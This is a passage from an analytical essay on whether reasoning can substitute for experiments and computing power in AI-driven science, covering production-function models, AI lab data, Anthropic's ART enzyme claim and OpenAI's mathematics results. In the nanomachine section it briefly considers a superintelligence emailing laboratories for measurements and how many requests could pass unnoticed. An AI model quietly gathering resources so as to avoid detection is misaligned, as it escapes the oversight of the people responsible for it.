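Culture also includes ideas that don't depend on new data. The essay notes that Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before they adopted the Hindu-Arabic ones, which make arithmetic much easier. Inventing a better way to write numbers required no new measurements, so a more intelligent Roman could have done it, though the same Roman could not have worked out how to prepare manioc by reasoning alone.

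The same distinction matters for the essay's question of whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or the next fifty years of research papers. The papers may well be the better choice, but they would contain fifty years of other people's reasoning as well as new observations, so choosing them doesn't show that data matter more than intelligence.

### From a factor of three to a factor of a billion

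A threefold increase in neurons is less than two doublings, the grandmaster's twentyfold advantage is between four and five doublings, and a billion-fold gain is about 30. Some differences between animals are nearly that large, but only between animals with very different amounts of hardware. For example, a human has about 285 million times as many neurons as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302.

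The average brain probably doesn't make the best possible use of its hardware, since some people seem to do much better with about the same amount. But these differences between people can't show how much better a brain could get. The fastest sprinters run less than twice as fast as a fit adult, and nobody could have worked out from that whether cars were possible or how fast they would go.

There is no reason to think the cleverest person who ever lived was close to the limit, either. Human intelligence evolved under physical constraints. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which is dangerous in a famine, and a baby with a much larger head might not survive birth. An AI's designers don't face these constraints, but removing them would mainly allow a bigger brain, which means more compute.

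## What does more thinking achieve when experiments and computing power are scarce?

Most scientists can run some experiments, but rarely as many as they would like. A superintelligence that joined a laboratory without adding to its instruments, budget or computers would face the same shortage. What it could achieve would depend on how well better thinking can make up for having too few experiments.

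### The case that experiments set the pace

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody could find out how cells age, or build a working fusion reactor, just by reading about every past experiment and thinking hard. A computer simulation may run faster than a real cell lives, but someone still has to check it against real cells, which can't be sped up.

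Dario Amodei expects far more from AI than Kelly did, yet he agrees that intelligence needs other things to work with. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra progress that a little more intelligence brings when nothing else changes. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He thinks particle physicists are in a similar position, because they have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

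Even so, Amodei guessed that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. He expects intelligent systems to find ways around many obstacles over time, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. His position is consistent, since someone can accept Kelly's point and still expect research to go much faster.

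Cancer research has several of these obstacles. When a tumour stops responding to a drug, a doctor can take a sample to find out why. But measuring what is in a cell kills it, according to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, so nobody can watch the same cell change. Researchers also have to wait five years to learn whether a treatment keeps patients free of cancer for that long. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, notes that making a drug more likely to work doesn't shorten the time needed to prove that it works.

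Suppose one candidate drug in ten works, and each trial takes five years. A company that tests candidates one after another would need ten trials on average, or 50 years. If a superintelligence could always pick a drug that works, the company would finish in five years. But a richer company that tested 30 candidates at once would have a 96% chance of finding a working drug in the same five years. Perfect choices would save the richer company 29 trials but almost no time.

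A better reasoner might also shorten the trial by finding a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that shows within months how patients will do in the long run. Researchers can trust a biomarker only after comparing it with what happened to patients years later. Finished trials may already contain the data for some of those comparisons, if someone took the right measurements and kept them.

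In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, extends the argument to all physical invention. He asks why Archimedes, one of the most brilliant people in history, didn't discover the bell curve, prove Fermat's Last Theorem or develop relativity. He answers that Archimedes lacked knowledge that other people took another two thousand years to gather. That is convincing for relativity, which grew out of measurements nobody could have made in ancient Greece. But the bell curve and Fermat's Last Theorem belong to mathematics, which Luuk accepts as an exception. A reasoner who could do two thousand years of mathematics in a week wouldn't have needed other people to develop it first.

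Luuk's better example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. He argues that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. But physicists used the theory for decades before they detected the particle, and an inventor often needs only a good chance that a design will work. Confirmation matters more in medicine, where a mistake could kill a patient.

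*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) imagines a world where machines do nearly all computer-based research better than people. Nathan DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects ideas, software and analyses to become abundant in that world, while time on telescopes and particle accelerators stays scarce. He considers the objection that machines that reason well should also choose experiments and check results more efficiently, and answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many measurements a problem needs.

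Some fields don't need experiments. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks for given limits on how many links each point may have and how many steps apart any two points may be. Between January and 7 October 2026, researchers replaced 192 records, changing 80 of the table's 126 entries. A computer can check each new network exactly, so researchers don't have to wait for laboratory results. DeBardeleben warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase in new records. The searches also used computing power, so they don't show what intelligence would add on its own.

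### How much do better choices speed up research?

Luuk tries to put a number on the value of choosing experiments well. In his model, a researcher has a pool of hypotheses, a fraction r of which are useful, and tests them one at a time. The researcher's intelligence, β, is the probability of picking the best hypothesis deliberately. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. The chance that a test pays off is then

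β + (1 − β) × r

A superintelligence's speed advantage is its chance of picking a useful hypothesis divided by an ordinary researcher's. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for the ordinary researcher and 0.9 for the superintelligence. If half the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times faster, because random picks often succeed anyway. If one in a hundred is useful, it is 8.3 times faster. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage rises toward a limit of 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

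Luuk also ran simulations with 100 linked yes-or-no choices, in which the researcher had to confirm some hypotheses before testing others. The superintelligence finished 1.8 to 8.9 times faster than the ordinary researcher, depending on the scenario. Even a perfect chooser needed the equivalent of about nine tests, whether the tests were fast or slow, so when each test took 100 times as long, the whole project took nearly 100 times as long.

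Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for people who expect sudden breakthroughs. A superintelligence has little to add if most hypotheses are useful. If most are useless, it has a large advantage, mainly because everyone else wastes so much time on them, but it still has to wait for the tests that matter.

The waiting is a real limit, but the maximum speedup of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. Nobody can be more than ten times better than a researcher who already picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. If ordinary researchers picked it once in a million attempts, and useful hypotheses were much rarer than that, the maximum would be close to a million. To estimate the advantage with this model, we would need to measure how well people choose hypotheses now, so this is another case where we don't know the headroom.

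The model also assumes that each test concerns a single hypothesis and takes a fixed time, which leaves out much of what a good experimenter does.

### Thirty tests instead of half a billion

One well-designed experiment can rule out many hypotheses at once. Suppose exactly one of a billion hypotheses is true. Testing them one by one takes about half a billion tests on average. If each test instead has a yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, 30 tests are enough. This is the dictionary reader's method applied to experiments, and it cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 17 million.

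Something similar works in real laboratories. Suppose one of 1,024 water samples is contaminated. A technician can give each sample a ten-digit binary number, then mix drops from all the samples whose first digit is 1, from all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Testing the ten mixtures gives the contaminated sample's number, one digit per mixture. Testing the samples one by one would take about 500 tests on average. The technician can also run all ten tests on the same day, because none depends on another's result.

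Scientific hypotheses are harder to test in groups than water samples. To rule out half of them at once, a researcher needs an experiment for which half predict one result and half predict the other. Suppose that only 1% of the remaining hypotheses predict a "yes" in any experiment the laboratory can run. Nearly every test then gives the expected "no", so a test provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average. Finding the right hypothesis among a billion would take about 370 such tests, even if every test worked perfectly.

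Unreliable results raise the number of tests further. If an otherwise ideal test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it provides at most about 0.53 bits of information, and the researcher needs about 56 tests instead of 30. If it is wrong 40% of the time, which can happen when chance strongly affects the outcome, the researcher needs more than 1,000.

Choosing good experiments also takes computing power, because the researcher has to work out what each hypothesis predicts. For a theory about a living cell, that may require a long simulation. Comparing a billion hypotheses across a million possible experiments would take a quadrillion predictions. A better reasoner could avoid most of this work by grouping similar hypotheses, but may still lack the computing power to find the best experiment.

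The true explanation may not be among those being considered. Astronomers who looked for an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit would have found nothing however efficiently they searched, because the cause was a flaw in Newton's theory. DeBardeleben worries that every project in a laboratory can look sensible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, so he suggests reserving some instrument time for experiments that could overturn it.

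DeBardeleben also cites a study in which Pal and colleagues ran a program that generated and connected ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding links between the ones it had. He concludes that at some stage an experiment may be worth more than another round of thought. That seems right, though a superintelligence might reach that stage much later than this program did.

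Even 30 perfect tests can take a long time if each one depends on the result of the last. The series would take two and a half years if each test took a month, and 150 years if each were a five-year cancer trial.

Choosing tests well matters less when testing is cheap. Chemists can attach a DNA label to each of a billion different molecules, mix them all with a protein in one tube, wash away the ones that don't stick, and read the labels of the rest. This shows which molecules stick to the protein, but not which would be safe in a patient. Better choices are most valuable between these extremes, when tests are too expensive to run by the million but quick enough to run a few dozen.

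### Could a nanomachine work without trial runs?

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could design molecular machines, such as diamond nanobots, with little or no trial and error. This is the extreme form of the argument about experiments. Hotz dismissed the nanobots when the two debated.

One critic replies that such a nanomachine would require a long programme of laboratory work, however intelligent its designer. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because people have already measured how each component behaves. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a nanomachine's parts. As in chemistry, exact calculations take far too much computing, so a designer has to use approximations and often needs experiments to learn which ones to trust.

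Uncertainty about individual parts can also add up. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts that must all work, and the designer is 99% sure of each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole machine works is about 1 in 23,000. If the designer is 99.99% sure of each part, the chance rises to about 90%. A modest improvement in each prediction can therefore turn a design that is very unlikely to work into a likely success, but only if the existing data can justify that much confidence.

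Yudkowsky answers that the critic's reasoning would also have ruled out AlphaFold 2, and that a designer can choose molecules that are easy to predict. Others who agree with him say that only the basic parts need a detailed simulation. Once engineers know how a transistor behaves, they can design a circuit without tracking every electron. A designer could also check a fast approximation against a slower, more accurate one or against published measurements. If the data fit several explanations, the designer could look for a machine that would work under all of them.

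These are good reasons to expect that fewer experiments would be needed, but none of them shows that the number could fall to zero. The easily predicted molecules may not include a suitable one, and no single design may work under every remaining explanation. AlphaFold 2 also learned from an archive of measured structures, and no such archive exists for nanomachines. The critic's case is incomplete too, because we can't infer from the weaknesses of today's approximations how good the best possible ones would be.

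An AI wouldn't have to work without any tests, though both sides spend much of their effort arguing about whether it could. One of Yudkowsky's defenders suggests that it could email a research laboratory and ask for the measurement it most needed. The critic could fairly reply that this concedes the need for experiments. The number of experiments and how unusual they looked would then matter, but neither side offers an estimate. Thirty routine measurements from different laboratories might attract no attention, while 30,000 attempts to build prototypes would be hard to hide.

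### Thinking and experiments as inputs

Economists have a standard way to describe how well one input can replace another. It is called the constant-elasticity production function. With thinking and experiments as equally weighted inputs, it is

Y = (½ × T^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, such as discoveries per year, T is the amount of thinking and E is the number of experiments. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will run about σ% fewer experiments per unit of thinking.

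When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/T + 1/E)

If thinking rises to a billion while experiments stay at 1, the term 1/T almost disappears and output nearly doubles, to just under 2 discoveries. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the square root of T × E, and the same increase in thinking multiplies output by about 31,600.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a billion-fold rise in thinking |
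|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no change) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 217 |
| 1 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 250 million |

If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to what more thinking can achieve, but at 1 or above there is none. A researcher could easily fail to tell an elasticity of 0.8 from one of 1 in real data, yet the difference changes the result in the table by a factor of about 2,000.

The result also depends on the weights. If thinking had a weight of 0.9 and experiments 0.1, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2.

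This formula makes the disagreement between Kelly and his opponents more exact, but it may describe research poorly. In the search among a billion hypotheses, better thinking can replace nearly all of the half a billion tests but none of the last 30. Because thinking stops substituting for experiments at that point, no single elasticity fits the whole search. Economists also estimate elasticities from much smaller changes, and nobody knows whether a figure that fits one doubling of thinking would fit 30 doublings.

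Amodei's point about finding ways round obstacles raises a further problem for the formula, which treats the supply of experiments as fixed. Thinking can increase that supply, because when someone invents a faster kind of experiment, a laboratory can run more tests with the same staff and budget.

### Estimates for AI research

AI research is a convenient source of data on this question because most of its experiments are computer programs. Its two main inputs are researchers' thinking and computing power, and companies pay for both.

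In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of researchers and computing changed as one became cheaper relative to the other. If companies switch readily to the cheaper input, the two are good substitutes, but if the mix stays the same whatever the prices, more of one achieves little without more of the other.

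Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they counted all the computing power available for research. Computing had become cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had used much more of it per person. With equal weights, an elasticity of 2.6 would mean that a billion-fold increase in thinking would multiply output by more than 300 million.

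They then allowed for the growth of the leading models by measuring computing as the number of experiments near those models' size that it could run. They did this because a test on a small network may be weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger. Each of these large experiments had become more expensive, even though computing had become cheaper. On this measure, the estimated elasticity was about −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in the formula, so the natural reading is that the elasticity is close to zero and that extra thinking can't replace large experiments at all.

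The choice between the two estimates depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer grew with the amount of computing power used, so one small test would have understated it, which favours the lower estimate. But a careful researcher could have compared the two at several small sizes, noticed the transformer's lead widening, and predicted that its advantage would be larger still in a large model. A more intelligent researcher might therefore need fewer large experiments, which favours a figure above zero.

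Neither estimate is strong evidence about superintelligence. Both use data from four companies over about a decade, and companies rarely publish exact figures for their research computing. Whitfill and Wu also measured thinking by the number of researchers and what they cost. Their data can show what happened when companies hired more people, but greater intelligence may have a different effect.

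More recent figures from OpenAI have a similar problem. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Each active experimenter was also running a record number of experiments. The extra thinking may have made this possible, but OpenAI's computing power also grew, which may explain part of the rise. More experiments also don't guarantee more discoveries.

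AI agents complicate the comparison because they also run on computers. If a company has a fixed number of chips, running agents leaves less computing time for experiments. The company could do a billion times more thinking on the same chips only if its agents needed far fewer operations for each thought. So even with an elasticity well above 1, it couldn't overcome a shortage of chips by running more copies of the same agent, and would need a more efficient one.

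### Who discovered ART?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a result that seemed to show directly what AI can add to biology without new measurements. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its Claude model discovered the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists." CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses. It stores short pieces of genetic information between repeated stretches of DNA, and scientists have turned it into a tool for editing genes.

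Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search public DNA databases for unfamiliar reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. While reading raw DNA from viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a short sequence repeating at regular intervals. The instructions hadn't mentioned repeats, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*.

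Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein beside it. Human scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, as repeats do in CRISPR. But the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

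The search was fast. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that an expert would take weeks or even months to find the enzymes and pick out 20. Running so many agents at once could explain most of the speed, so it doesn't mean that Claude made better use of its time than an expert would. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, they spent about 20,000 hours on the task, while six months of full-time work comes to about 1,000, though an hour of an agent's work may not be comparable to an hour of a person's.

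Within days, a biologist questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched its own. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist there, says he first found the enzymes in 2022, according to The Insider's Russian report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. His group identified their associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had used Anthropic's models for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

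Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre hasn't shown that his drafts reached the model, and an outsider would need access to Anthropic's training records to check.

If Anthropic is right, Claude found in 21 hours something that a specialist group had also found but not yet published. That would be impressive, but comparing 21 hours with four years is still unfair. Mestre's four years began when he found the enzymes and include whatever his group has learned about them since, so they don't measure how long it took anyone to notice the repeats. Anthropic's 21 hours leave out the laboratory work, the time its staff spent preparing the search, the computing used to train Claude and, if Mestre's suspicion is right, some of his group's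 thinking.

Both groups relied on other people's measurements. The agents searched public databases of DNA that biologists had sequenced over decades. Mestre says his group identified the RNAs by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, and that these were the same data Anthropic says its AI found by itself. If so, important evidence had been available for about four years before Anthropic's announcement, and someone only had to notice it. Hindustan Times reports that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups may have been close to the same idea.

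The discovery is therefore evidence that existing records contain things people have missed, or at least haven't published, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude can do without experiments. The similarity to CRISPR suggests that scientists might be able to program ART to target chosen stretches of DNA, but the repeats could have other explanations. To choose between them, someone will probably have to change the repeats or remove the enzyme and see what happens to the virus.

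## What tests could separate intelligence from computing power?

Anthropic's agents found ART in old data, but nobody gave the same files and the same amount of computing to an older model or a team of biologists. So we can't tell how much of the result came from good reasoning and how much from running 950 agents at once. Better tests could separate the two, and researchers have already run some that come close.

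### What each side should expect

Casado, Hotz, Shapira and Yudkowsky made no predictions for the case where compute and data both stay the same, but their arguments imply some.

If Shapira and Yudkowsky are right, newer systems should keep solving problems that older ones can't, even when the older ones run many times more operations. The advantage should appear in chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and a better reasoner should need far fewer experiments than a worse one.

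If Casado and Hotz are right, a newer system should lose much of its advantage over an older one when both get the same compute for training and answering. The remaining advantage should shrink from one generation to the next and be largest in subjects like chess, where people know all the rules. On problems that depend on measurements, strong and weak reasoners should stop making progress at about the same point.

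*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives another reason to expect uneven results. It argues that the number of possibilities would overwhelm an intelligence with no learned sense of what matters, and that language models avoid this by absorbing such a sense from human writing. If so, their advantage should be smallest on problems unlike anything people have written about.

Both sides expect some improvement, so a small gain would not settle the dispute. A test would be more useful if sceptics said in advance what gain they think is impossible, such as matching the performance of today's best model with a thousandth of the operations, and believers said what failure would change their minds.

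| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Counts against believers | Counts against sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new methods on the same problems | Operations and training data | The method | Each generation gains less than the last | New methods solve problems that old ones miss with 1,000 times the operations |
| Training only on records from before a discovery | Records and operations | The method | Better methods get no closer to the discovery | A model makes the discovery without hints |
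| Re-analysis of old public data | Data and operations | The reasoner | Better reasoners find nothing new that holds up | Better reasoners keep finding things that later measurements confirm |
| Laboratory problems | Starting records, experiments and operations | The reasoner | Everyone needs about as many experiments | The better reasoner needs a small fraction as many |

### Giving old and new methods the same operations

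Researchers could give an old and a new method the same 100 problems and raise the limit on computing operations step by step. They could then compare how many operations each method needs to solve 20 problems, then 40, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of methods.

A stricter version would also train both systems from scratch on the same text with the same number of operations, as Patel and Han did with small models. But models that small can't do research. Repeating the comparison at the scale of Llama 3.1 would take two enormous training runs, one using a method its developers knew was outdated. Companies have little reason to pay for that, so the closest comparisons use finished models whose training differed.

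### 68 open problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of questions, some famous and others barely studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered among the most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on those 68 in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

The test was designed to avoid faults that the mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out in earlier evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures, often don't reveal how much computing they used, and may have had help from expert mathematicians. Each model worked alone and made one attempt at each problem. It had no internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An attempt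 ended when the model produced a valid proof or had used $300 or 72 hours.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's first two successes are unlikely to have been luck, because over all its attempts it solved one problem six times out of six and the other four times out of four. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed. If each of those eight attempts had had an even chance of success, the chance of all eight failing would have been 1 in 256. Astra's cheapest solution cost $47, less than a sixth of the other models' spending limit.

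### Why a money limit is not an operation limit

The $300 limit applied to what companies charge for tokens, and a company can change its price per token without changing the model. The number of operations per token depends mainly on how much of the network the model uses for each token, and companies rarely publish that figure. A model that uses a trillion of its adjustable numbers for each token performs about ten times as many operations as one that uses 100 billion, but their companies could charge the same price.

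Astra's score depended on the prices used to count its spending. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices during the test, so Adamczewski and Bloom used GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. Astra had solved three problems, but the researchers left one out of its score because solving it had really cost $405. At Sol's prices, the same calculations would have scored three.

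A time limit doesn't fix the number of operations either, because a fast chip does more in 72 hours than a slow one. A token limit would come closer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related test of open problems in which each model can write up to a million tokens per attempt and gets four attempts per problem. But a token from a large model takes more operations than one from a small model. Models in that test can also search the web, so they don't all work from the same data.

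Even an exact limit on operations during the attempt would not account for the computing used in training. If OpenAI trained Astra with ten times as much computing as Sol, Astra's two solutions could be due to the extra computing, better methods, more mathematical training data or all three.

Lean also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's proof about distances between points that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the model had no good ideas.

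### What does extra computing add?

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and these raised its total from 2 solved problems to 5, so extra computing did help. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test. But the successful attempts cost only about $4,600, and the other 98% of the money went on failures. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems that Astra never solved.

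One of the three extra solutions answers a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it needn't be, using linear algebra, which mathematics students usually learn in their first year.

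Astra solved this problem twice, for $405 and $1,384. Nobody had to measure anything, and mathematicians had known linear algebra throughout those 95 years. People had missed an answer that was within reach of existing knowledge, which is what Shapira and Yudkowsky would expect, at least in mathematics.

A test in October 2026 allows a more direct comparison between a better model and more computing. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the answers. Astra on its own solved 7 problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that runs Astra with far more computing, solved 9 for $1,888, or 52 times as much money. Both used the same trained model, so unequal training can't explain the difference.

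In the previous round, OpenAI's model had solved 5 problems for $117. Its October entry also gained two solutions, for less than a third of the cost. That suggests improving the model was worth more than a 52-fold increase in spending. However, the two rounds used different problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power to train the newer model. A much better test would run the older model on the October problems, first with $36 and then with $1,888.

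### Could an older model have done it?

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that this shows progress only if earlier models couldn't have done the same. A mathematician soon got the result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available. OpenAI's success may therefore have come from trying many problems or prompting better, rather than from a more intelligent model.

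Something similar happened in August, when OpenAI announced ten new results from an internal version of Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi passes on a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of them in an ordinary chat window.

These repeats aren't entirely fair to the newer model, because people already knew which problems could be solved. A proper control would give the older model the whole original list, including the problems the newer one failed to solve, with the same number of operations for each.

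Leaving out failures also makes discoveries look cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. At Astra's prices, that would be about $4,000. The figure seems to leave out problems the model didn't solve. If failures used up 98% of the money, as they did in Epoch's attempts, the ten results would have cost about $200,000 at Astra's prices.

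### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written mostly by another unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. DeBardeleben reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each group answers one of those problems, the model solved about 9% of them.

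Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

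Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Checking those will be slow, because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

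A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written argument is right, either. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate OpenAI's claim.

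Even if most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are correct, they can't separate intelligence from computing power. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that some of the most prominent results, including one related to the Riemann hypothesis, didn't follow the usual procedure. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

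Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. With the full list, an independent group could run older models on the same problems and count the operations.

The Navier–Stokes solution shows how much computing a single result can involve. DeBardeleben says as many as 10,000 agents worked on it. OpenAI said the agents found the solution in about 88 hours and took 17 more to formalise and verify it. If all 10,000 ran for the whole 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI used their ideas and about $15 million of computing, and OpenAI denied the allegations.

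The 68 Erdős problems offer a better before-and-after comparison, because Bloom chose them before anyone had solved them. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 as solved by people or AI systems by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's October release. Astra had tried all 68 and solved only 5, so others solved at least 12 of the problems it had failed, within about two months and with almost the same mathematical literature. Reasoning could therefore do more with existing knowledge than Astra did. But we don't know whether the newer model reasoned better or just used more computing power.

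### A claim about computational hardness itself

On 26 October OpenAI claimed that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The claim matters directly to the argument from complexity. The hypothesis concerns a standard version of one of Adams's examples, finding values that make a logical expression true. It holds that in the worst case, the number of steps any method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had long assumed that it was true.

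OpenAI released the proof so that experts could study it. If it is correct, there are methods that beat every fixed exponential rate once the problem is large enough. These methods could still be far too slow to use. One that took 2^(N/log₂ N) steps for N variables, for example, would need about 2^100 steps for 1,000 variables. The disproof wouldn't show that P equals NP, but it would be a case of an AI finding room for improvement where most experts believed there was none.

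The same announcement included a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, is well defined. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the rules of the problem's $1 million prize exclude. OpenAI's advisers at first kept the 1,147-page manuscript private but have since released it, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, though published assessments of some parts are still very incomplete. Until experts agree on what the model proved, nobody can use the result as evidence for either side.

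### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. Researchers could hold data and computing power fixed by training several models on the same old books and papers with the same number of operations, changing only the method of learning. If better methods got closer to Einstein's theory, that would suggest physicists in 1911 had enough data and lacked only the reasoning.

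A failure would be harder to interpret, because people had written so little by then. In 2025 a group that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth described a language model for studying the past, trained on 80 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 195 times as much text. If a model trained on so little failed to find general relativity, it might be because the model never learned to reason well, not because the physics was out of reach.

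The questions can also give away the answer. Asking a model trained on texts up to 1911 to explain Mercury's orbit by changing the theory of gravity does part of Einstein's work for it. A fair test would mix that problem with others from the same period and ask for a probability for each possible explanation. In 1846, for example, astronomers explained the odd motion of Uranus by finding Neptune, a previously unknown planet. A model that proposes new physics for every anomaly should score badly, even if it is right about Mercury. Researchers would also have to remove later editions and modern introductions from the training data.

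Any problem solved after a model's training data end can serve the same purpose, so testers don't have to go back a century. The modern record is also large enough to train a capable model. Every model that Epoch has tested on the 68 Erdős problems has a published cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of them. Epoch could therefore keep testing those models on the problems that people have since solved, and drop those problems when it tests newer models.

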